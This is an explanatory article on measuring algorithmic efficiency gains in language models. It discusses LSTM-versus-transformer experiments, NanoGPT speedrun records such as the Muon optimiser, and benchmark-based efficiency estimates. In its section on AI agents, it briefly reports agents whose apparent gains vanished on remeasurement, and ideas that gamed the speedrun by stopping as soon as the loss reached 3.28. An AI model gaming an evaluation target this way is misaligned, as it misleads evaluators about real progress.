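A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, so it can have more parameters without more compute per token. The team didn't test this design but used an estimate of a twofold gain from other research. They scaled down the estimated gains from the smaller changes to account for the interactions they had measured.

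The 3.7 comes from a calculation, not an experiment. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's advice leads to a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The team used the Chinchilla formula to estimate this model's loss, then calculated that a well-balanced model would need only about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP to reach it. The same calculation gives a gain of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and nearly 10 at 2025 budgets. The gain grows with compute even though no slope in the formula changes.

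This calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain at the 2023 budget falls to about 2.4. The total would stay the same, because the team trained its transformers with a good allocation and calculated the Kaplan version by subtracting the penalty. With a smaller penalty, more of the total gain would be attributed to the switch from LSTMs. The paper also acknowledges that it's unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's advice.

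The revised total of 3,360 is about 81% of 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. The first version of the paper came closer, with a total of 6,930, and several commentators still use its figures. Better tokenizers (1.68×) and better data (up to 3×) could raise the revised total to about 17,000, but the team left them out because the estimates were too uncertain. The near match is weak evidence for the reconstruction, because the 22,000 figure is so uncertain that a reconstructed total of 300 would also have been compatible with it.

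### Progress relative to what?

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all with the same design, on exponentially growing budgets. Compared with an ordinary transformer, every model has a twofold gain, so the rate of progress is zero. Compared with an LSTM, the gain keeps growing. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the fitted slopes imply that this gain grows by about 48% a year. The estimate in the first version of the paper was 63%.

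Both rates are correct, but the comparison with an LSTM doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know how much better next year's methods will be than this year's. The forecaster could instead compare each year's best method with the previous year's at that year's budget, then multiply the yearly gains. This would count the Transformer once, in the year when developers adopted it, and record no progress in years when they only scaled up. The total would still depend on when developers switched to the Transformer, which would count as a 77-fold gain in 2017 but about a 1,300-fold gain in 2023.

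Forethought uses the first version's curves to ask how fast methods improved at a fixed budget. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the growing budgets of notable models, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. That lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13, and most of the 155 still comes from the Transformer. (The first version's own text gives a gain of 20 at 10^18 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with its other numbers, since the Transformer alone was worth 26 at a smaller budget.)

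This matters for proposals to limit AI development by capping the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year at all scales, such a cap becomes useless within a few years. Forethought argues that if most of that fall came from scaling up, a cap would work better than earlier estimates implied, and there would be less need to restrict research as well. Sanderson and colleagues stress, also correctly, that some improvements would continue under any limit on hardware, though the ones they tested are small.

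### Five orders of magnitude

The weakest part of the argument is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. The largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger. Ho, who largely accepts the case for scale dependence in his newsletter for Epoch AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating" and suspects the team couldn't afford bigger runs.

With the fitted slopes, a 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 25. If the LSTM slope were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the factor would be 14, and with a slope of 0.062 it would be 46. An error of 0.005 in one slope therefore changes the result by almost a factor of two. The irreducible loss is uncertain too. At the lower of the two measured thresholds, more than half of the total loss was still reducible, so the runs give little evidence of where either curve levels off.

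Gundlach and colleagues gave the LSTM a single layer at every size, while their transformers got deeper as they got wider. They had good reason to do this at small scale, where one layer beat two at both the smallest and largest sizes they checked and also had the steeper slope. But a one-layer LSTM with 2023's compute would be so wide that nobody would build it. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs. The team acknowledges that unusually good settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. In their own runs, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

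Other choices could bias the result either way. In the published settings, the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which leaves little room for transformers' advantage on long texts. The LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, which may have hurt its performance. But the LSTM was trained with a modern optimiser and learning rate schedule that didn't exist in 2012, so it is a stronger baseline than the LSTMs of that year.

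The fixed gain of 2 for mixtures of experts is probably too low. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 7 to 11, although the upper figure compares two companies' whole training runs and so includes the effects of every other difference between the runs. Forethought cites two scaling studies that found gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The studies differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. Using a gain of 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 12,000.

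The estimate for tokenizers may be too high. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes traces it to a comparison with a tokenizer built from English text alone but used on many languages, which few developers would do. He points out that GPT-2's tokenizer from 2019 compresses text at most 15% worse than a recent one.

This means the figure of 3,360 is best read as showing that scale dependence could produce a gain of about that size. It doesn't undermine the finding that transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs over the range tested.

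### Better data

The experiments also provide almost no evidence about the effect of training data, because the team trained and tested every model on text from the same collection. They cite a study in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset.

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that much of developers' progress came from better text. In Millidge's account, developers mostly scaled up from 2022 to 2024, and larger changes to architectures and optimisers returned only recently. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, finds this persuasive, noting that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but scale-dependent algorithms can't.

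A 2026 blog post, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the model recipe and the training text. It took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 one improved it by a factor of 3.7.

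The post describes the gains from models and data as mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Its efficiency figures suggest otherwise, since independent gains would multiply to a 44-fold improvement over the six years, but the joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. As with the ablations, the separate gains together overstate the combined gain.

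The researchers also doubt that the result carries over to large models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering helps them most. A developer with a huge budget may do better with a larger, messier collection than with many passes over a small clean one. Some of the model changes were also meant to keep very large runs stable, a benefit which small runs would not reveal.

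Data probably matters less to the 22,000-fold estimate than to benchmark scores, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts. Training on better educational material, for example, may teach a model to answer exam questions without making it much better at predicting old newspaper articles.

### Byrnes's decomposition

Byrnes's post, which he heavily revised in February 2026, sorts all "algorithmic progress" in language models into five kinds. He wrote it quickly and has never trained a language model, so his numbers are rough guesses.

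| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | mixture of experts, new optimisers | under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla |
| Longer contexts | forms of attention that need less memory | important, but no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Flash Attention, less precise arithmetic | perhaps 20× over a careless first attempt, with a ceiling |
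| Data | expert-written examples, training on a better model's output | important, but no figure |
| Changes that aren't about efficiency | reasoning, images, the use of tools | none |

The first estimate comes to about 30% a year, far below the usual claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that better methods were raising efficiency about fourfold a year. Byrnes can't see where such a rate could have come from over seven years of transformers, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at 60% would count the same improvement twice by adding that gain.

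One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gave figures for that share, and they support Byrnes on this point. The share was 30% for a model trained on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and about 40% for Meta's largest models in 2024 and 2025. It barely rose, although engineers worked hard to keep it from falling as clusters grew. Another commenter objected that Amodei had estimated the current rate of progress, not an average over seven years. Byrnes changed the wording but doubted that progress had been much slower in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements to find.

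As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, optimisation 2.5 and data 8. These factors multiply to 600 because he chose them to fit. Other combinations would fit equally well, so the example shows that his decomposition is possible but gives it little support.

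The most substantial criticism in the comments was that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than 40 innovations. The commenter listed many others from recent Chinese models, including Muon, an optimiser that may double efficiency by itself. A co-author replied that these were important but came after mid-2023, where both the study and the 22,000-fold estimate stop. After this and other comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms to 10, from between 3 and 5.

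The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two openly published model families from 2023 to reach a given score on a common-sense test. No published algorithm explains the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so the cause could be data, though it could also be undisclosed methods. Either way, the older model's tenfold advantage supports Whitfill's objection that some labs have much better methods than others.

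People also disagreed about how to classify some advances. One reader argued that reinforcement learning belongs under efficiency, because a small model trained that way can match a much larger one trained without it, and that synthetic data is an algorithmic improvement, because better algorithms produce it. Data and algorithms are hard to separate in AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from games against itself. Millidge, by contrast, classifies the recent success of reinforcement learning as largely a data breakthrough, because pretraining had finally made models good enough to earn some reward by trial and error.

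## The NanoGPT speedrun: training time to a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, running since May 2024, to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every participant uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28 nats (a perplexity of about 27) on held-out web text from the FineWeb collection. The starting point, a modern copy of the smallest GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, reached this loss in 45 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced a record of 6.7 seconds on 28 October 2026.

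Hernandez and Brown also used a fixed target, AlexNet's accuracy, but most of the networks they compared had been tuned for other goals, whereas speedrun contestants tune everything for the target. Contestants also publish their code and logs, so readers can check how a model was trained instead of inferring it from a paper.

*Modded-NanoGPT*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the contest's page from early 2025, gives the rules. Contestants may change the model, the optimiser and the batch size, but not the stream of training or validation tokens. So when one participant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by switching to a better tokenizer, the time didn't count, although the record was then about 3 minutes. Because the loss varies from run to run, a new record needs enough runs to show that the average loss is 3.28 or lower (p < 0.01). The measured time excludes compiling the code, which takes several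 minutes.

### The main records

The table shows some of the largest steps among more than 90 records.

| Date | Change | Record before | Record after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min | 30% |
| October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 21% |
| October 2024 | New activation function, normalised attention, better initial weights | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 32% |
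| November 2024 | Extra shortcuts between layers, limits on extreme outputs | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 24% |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a library for faster attention, with much longer sequences | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 30% |
| January 2025 | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer, learning rate changes | 204 s | 188.5 s | 8% |
| 2026 | Smaller attention vectors, 8-bit arithmetic in more layers | 73.8 s | 67.8 s | 8% |
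| 2026 | A bundle including fewer layers, a table of short token sequences and new optimisers | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 41% |
| October 2026 | Hints from a much larger table of token sequences | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 83% |

Muon is the contest's best-known invention. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts the size of each parameter's step separately, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix of weights at once. It averages recent gradients into a matrix $G$, with singular value decomposition $G = USV^\top$. The diagonal entries of $S$ are the update's strengths in a set of independent directions, and a few strong directions can dominate the rest. Muon replaces $G$ with approximately $UV^\top$, which gives every direction about the same strength.

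Computing the decomposition exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales $G$ so that no strength exceeds 1, and then applies this step five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each step turns a strength $s$ into $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$. After five steps, directions with initial strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 have strengths of 0.71 and 0.70. The strengths do not converge to exactly 1, but the inventors found that this hardly matters.

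According to the contest's page, Muon makes training about 1.5 times as sample-efficient and adds less than 2% to the running time. The record that introduced it was only 1.26 times as fast as the one before, but later refinements and a better division of Muon's work among the eight chips sped up training further. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since adopted Muon.

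In the latest record, the computer's otherwise idle CPUs look up which tokens followed each short sequence in a collection of 37 billion tokens while the GPUs train the network. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that recur only a few times in that collection, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. But most of the gain comes from more ordinary repetition, such as stock phrases in birthday wishes and advertisements.

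The table is essentially the pure memoriser of the counting model, with a neural network added to handle whatever the table doesn't contain. It is a clever way to reach the target, but it draws on about 50 times as much text as the early-2025 record used for training, so it would be odd to read the sixfold speedup as a sixfold gain in learning efficiency. A large model already trained on trillions of tokens would probably gain less from such a table.

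### Fewer operations or faster ones

A contestant can reduce training time by using fewer operations to reach the target loss or by running the same operations faster. A compute curve shows only the reduction in operations.

By early 2025, the record run used 0.73 billion tokens, 13.7 times fewer than the original's 10 billion. The run was 15 times faster, so the time per token had hardly changed. Gundlach's forum post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a follow-up to the LSTM and transformer experiments, extends this comparison into 2026. He had language models estimate the training FLOP of each record and found that faster execution had contributed only about a 1.1-fold gain since the contest began.

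This figure understates what the engineers did. Three records from autumn 2024 came almost entirely from faster execution: dividing up Muon's calculations, upgrading the PyTorch software library, and storing intermediate results in 16 bits. Together, they made training 1.33 times as fast. If the total gain from engineering is only 1.1, other changes must have made each operation slower, or the FLOP estimates are off. Some engineering gains offset the extra time taken by algorithms that would otherwise have been too slow.

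The contest also leaves out some earlier gains, because its first program already had the fast attention code and other optimisations that OpenAI lacked in 2019. For the larger GPT-2 model, Gundlach estimates that such improvements made training about 2.25 times more efficient between 2019 and 2024, though his inputs are so uncertain that the true factor could be close to 1.

A single record can trade one of the two kinds of saving for the other. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the record in May 2026. Their method removes the part of each attention output that repeats the current token's own information. The strength of the removal is adjustable for each attention head, which adds 36 parameters. On the students' test machine, cutting the run from 1,440 steps to 1,410 saved 1.64 seconds but left the loss at 3.283, just over the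 limit. Adding the new parameters lowered the loss to 3.279, but the extra arithmetic took 1.09 seconds, leaving a net gain of 0.55 seconds.

### Two years or seven?

From May 2024 to March 2026 the record fell 31-fold, equivalent to a factor of 6.5 a year. That sounds far faster than the estimates for language models in general, but many of the ideas were older than the contest. METR used a language model to help sort the first 77 records by where their central idea came from:

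| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6× |

Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new technique, Muon, compared with about a third of the later records. Much of the early progress therefore came from updating a 2019 design to 2024 standards.

Gundlach handles this by spreading the gain over the seven years from GPT-2 to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. He and his colleagues had inferred nearly the same rate for small models, about 1.58-fold a year, from their own experiments, although he says the match looks "suspiciously close". But for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the speedrun implies a gain of 6.8-fold and the experiments only 2.85-fold.

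Both figures exclude gains from better data, because the contest fixes the training text. Including better text and better use of it raises Gundlach's total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, not far below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The additional factor of ten comes from one comparison on one benchmark and relies on a guess about how many times GPT-2 was trained on its full dataset.

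### The shape of the trend

The record time fell steeply, flattened and then fell again. It stood at 12 minutes in mid-October 2024, 5 minutes a month later and 3 minutes by mid-January 2025. It then stayed near 3 minutes until July. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the next improvements, which brought the time down to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026 the record was 86 seconds, and in October it fell to 6.7 seconds.

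Progress can also be plotted against the number of records set so far. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), summarised in Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, did this for video-game speedruns, in which players try to finish a game as fast as possible. In 25 categories of game, improvements shrank as records accumulated, and the cumulative improvement closely followed a power law in the number of records. A model based on this pattern predicted new records better than assuming no change. There was too little data to tell whether machine-learning benchmarks behave the same way, because even the longest-running ones had only about a dozen improvements.

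One statistical test, published on a forum, found a break in the trend of NanoGPT speedrun times at record 12, the switch to FlexAttention. On logarithmic axes, the time fell with a slope of 0.80 against record number before the break and 0.53 after it. The break is easy to see without a test, since the first 11 improvements averaged 18% each and later ones 1 or 2%.

Whether a power law describes the second phase is more doubtful. It predicts that each record should bring a smaller percentage gain than the last, and the times that Brunborg lists don't behave that way:

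| Records | Average cut per record | Cut predicted by a slope of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 40 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 40 to 60 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 60 to 80 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 80 to 91 | 2.0% | 0.6% |

For the next two records, the power law predicts a combined fall of about 1%, but the actual fall was 90%. Erdil and Sevilla's model predicts that, if benchmarks follow a power law, about one improvement in fifty will be more than ten times the size of recent ones. Two such jumps in just over 90 records is about that rate, though two events are too few to confirm it.

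Record number is also a strange measure of progress, because a contestant can submit seven changes one at a time or all at once. The 41% record combined at least seven. Video game players have less freedom to choose how they group their improvements.

### Does efficiency grow as a power of effort?

A more meaningful horizontal axis would be the resources that people put in. One conjecture is that efficiency $A$ grows as a power of cumulative research effort $R$:

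$$A \propto R^{\,r}$$

In a standard economic model of research by Charles Jones, the growth rate of efficiency $A$ is proportional to current effort multiplied by $A^{-\beta}$. If ideas get harder to find, $\beta$ is positive, and adding up effort over time makes efficiency a power law in cumulative effort, with exponent $r = 1/\beta$.

Part of the evidence is that progress in several fields seems to divide about evenly between using more resources and using them better. Roughly half of the improvement in chess programs between Deep Blue and 2015 came from hardware and half from software. If research effort and computing resources both grow at a rate $g$, efficiency grows at $rg$, and its share of the combined growth is $r/(1+r)$. An even split then means $r = 1$. For image classifiers, one estimate of algorithms' share is 40%, which gives an $r$ of about 0.7, but a more direct estimate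 for the same field is 2.5. For the US economy as a whole, $r$ seems to be about 0.3. These numbers are all within a factor of ten of one another, which is about as much as one can claim for the conjecture. Nobody has a good theoretical reason why $r$ should be near 1.

METR (2026) estimated that people had worked about 1,650 hours on the speedrun by April 2026, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. The first $50,000 or so of work produced a 14-fold speedup, at about $200 for each 1%. The remaining $200,000 produced a further 2.3-fold speedup, at about $2,500, or 16 hours, for each 1%. But the early ideas were cheap mainly because other people had already paid for the research behind them.

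Cumulative effort grew fivefold during the later period, so under a power law a 1% improvement should have taken five times as much effort at the end as at the beginning. METR found no such increase. It estimates that $\beta$ is about zero, which means efficiency grows exponentially with effort, but it doubts this would hold over a wider range.

The estimates of hours worked are unreliable. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who remembered spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. For the other records, it used a language model to estimate the hours from each code change. These estimates agreed only weakly with the contributors' memories and were about 37% too low in total, so METR scaled them up. Because they were based only on the final code, they may well miss a gradual rise in the number of failed attempts behind it. One contributor also reported about 500 hours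 of background thinking and discussion, which METR left out.

Both contributors say that failed ideas take up most of the time. In a rare account of such failures, the Yale students report trying a couple of dozen ideas and dropping about a third after a single run. Several new optimisers failed because they needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole run. Shortening the training sequences saved time per step, but every change of length made the software recompile, which took more time than the shorter sequences saved.

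### What AI agents have achieved

By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a human. According to Brunborg's list, each cut training time by 0.5% to 1.3%, about the usual amount for that stage. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human had spotted. METR rated all four records as fairly shallow but noted that recent human records were similar. Nobody outside the teams knows how much the humans steered or how many attempts failed.

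METR's second study had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for model use and GPU time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but the figure for Opus ranges from $120 to $14,400 depending on whether 1% of human progress costs $1,000 or $10,000.

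The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs" or fitted too closely to the target, for example by stopping as soon as the loss reached 3.28.

Agents have done better on a separate track, which focuses on the optimiser and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 had cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Two agents made about 10,000 runs between them, and staff stepped in about 100 times. Human contestants soon overtook them. In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps when the human record was 2,600. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect's report on the test, shows that Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps,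 closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. No model came up with a fundamentally new method. Still, such a large difference between models released within the same year suggests that METR's modest results from July were already becoming outdated.

On the main track, Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.3. Brunborg's list has no record at 77.3 seconds, but it shows a fall from 79.2 to 76.3 around that point. Records are also getting harder to classify as human or AI. The Yale students, for instance, took some of their ideas from research sessions with language models.

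Agents may also recall existing improvements instead of finding their own. When METR started them from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one. METR discarded those runs and started from a March 2026 record instead, because none of the models had knowledge of later records.

### One target, and a very small model

Two years of tuning have fitted the code closely to one measure, the time it takes to reach a fixed loss. The Yale students found that the last 200 steps almost entirely determine whether a run passes, and that any new learning rate schedule does worse than the existing one because contestants have tuned that one by hand. Some records wouldn't help anyone with a different goal, such as one that saved 0.4% by ruling out impossible continuations of a token during the final test.

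The run is also tiny. It used 0.73 billion tokens and about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, some 24,000 times less compute than a typical notable model of 2023. Some evidence suggests that the gains survive a modest increase in size. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying that many of the improvements in nanochat, the small model in Byrnes's cost comparison, came from the speedrun. Contestants also scaled up the October 2024 code to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2's score on a common-sense test 2.5 times more cheaply than Karpathy's own version. At the original size, the same code was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, so it lost part of its advantage when the number of parameters increased twelvefold.

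## Efficiency measured by benchmark scores instead of loss

Speedrun contestants all work toward one published loss, but analysts comparing the most capable models turned to benchmark scores, which outsiders can measure themselves. They couldn't compare these models by loss because by 2023 the leading developers had mostly stopped publishing it. Loss also doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, on which developers increasingly relied.

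In a 2025 forum essay, the writer started from the loss-based estimate by Ho and colleagues, a halving time of about eight months, or roughly threefold a year. The writer judged that over the previous two years better methods had improved performance on practical tasks such as unsupervised programming faster than that, by about 4.5-fold a year and possibly much more. The writer also thought progress in loss had probably fallen below threefold as companies shifted effort to reinforcement learning and better data. The writer made these estimates by eye and warned that they depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since competition programming and mathematics had improved much faster than other skills.

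### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Early language models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind join benchmarks together with a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ is

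$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - d_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's capability, $d_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_j$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. If one model scores 50% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, the gap shows how much harder the second test is, and a newer model tested only on the hard one can then be compared with older models. The team fitted all the constants together to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with at least four benchmarks per model. They left dates and training compute out of the fit, so it doesn't assume any trend. On the resulting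 scale, where WinoGrande's difficulty is zero, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The index's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a Bayesian fit now gives every other model an interval as well as a score. Equally difficult benchmarks can respond differently to progress. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

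In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The speed-up may not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in three of four measures, but those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models to do well. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

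### From capability to compute: about sixfold a year

To get an efficiency figure, the Rosetta Stone team assumed that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute $C$:

$$\theta_m = k \ln C_m + q_m$$

The constant $k$ is the return on compute, and $q_m$ is the quality of the model's methods, including its training data. Suppose a newer model has the same capability as an older one but its quality is higher by $\Delta q$. Setting the two expressions for capability equal gives the saving in compute:

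$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = e^{\Delta q / k}$$

$k$ is hard to find because newer methods and larger training runs go together across all models, a problem Ho and colleagues also had with their 231 published results. The team avoided this by using families of models that were each trained by one developer with the same recipe at several sizes. This also partly answers Whitfill's objection, because methods don't vary within a family. But only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each.

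The average $k$ was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With that value, the quality of the most capable models rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$ each year.

| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly rise in quality | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
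| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

A smaller $k$ raises the estimate for the same reason that a shallower slope on a loss curve does, and it also attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. The team were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Together, the intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold. The paper describes its estimate as broadly consistent with earlier work, but a range that wide would also be consistent with very different estimates.

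The paper's alternative calculations vary almost as much. Estimating $k$ from every model with known compute gave 2.7-fold a year, which is probably too low because the larger models also had better methods. A regression of capability on compute and date gave about 20-fold. Following the models with the highest $q$ at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave about ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. This tracks the best methods more closely, since the most capable model may simply be the largest, but it also favours models whose compute has been underestimated.

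All of these calculations use one $k$ for old and new methods, so they can't detect the scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found by comparing transformers with LSTMs.

### Later models that match earlier ones

The team's direct check doesn't require an estimate of $k$. They divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. Starting from the first model in each band with known training compute, they picked out each later model that used less compute than every earlier one, and fitted a line to the logarithm of compute. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold across ten bands, with a median of about 10-fold.

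The team put this check in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that improvement were repeated every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, in a year.

A forum analysis from December 2025 used the same approach for its main evidence. The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and used minimum scores instead of score bands.

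Twelve thresholds had enough record-setting models to fit a line. The median saving was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the logarithms, using the author's own weights, gave 57-fold. The author rounded this to 60, meaning the compute needed halves every two months. Much of the difference between the two figures comes from one threshold, a score of 45, where the records cover only seven months of 2025 and imply a 30,000-fold saving a year. Without that threshold, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

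The author checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher on the index and used about 11 times less training compute, equivalent to about a 47-fold reduction a year. However, the newer model reasons before answering, and it generated about seven times as many tokens on the benchmarks. By the author's price estimates, it cost about 11 times as much to run on them. But the two models were also close in ability before either was trained to act as an assistant, so the saving does not come only from shifting compute from training to running.

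One commenter argued that the results came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people regard as inefficient and as having reached their scores through sheer compute. When the author repeated the calculation without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter then withdrew the claim. Another commenter objected that some of the older models' scores were estimates of unknown origin. The author replied that starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores came from actual tests, gave similar results.

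The critic also objected that a method can't be reliable if its results range from about 1-fold to 19,000-fold, as they did when the author used only the most trustworthy compute figures. The author agreed that no single number deserved confidence, and gave 20-fold as an overall best guess, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. But most thresholds still gave a rate well above threefold, and the critic agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. The two made similar forecasts of how much the compute needed to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model would fall in one year, with the author predicting 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold.

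### The price of a given score

Prices offer a way to measure efficiency without knowing anyone's training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price that any provider charged. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they fitted

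$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

where $s$ is the score and $t$ is time in years. The price of a fixed score falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year.

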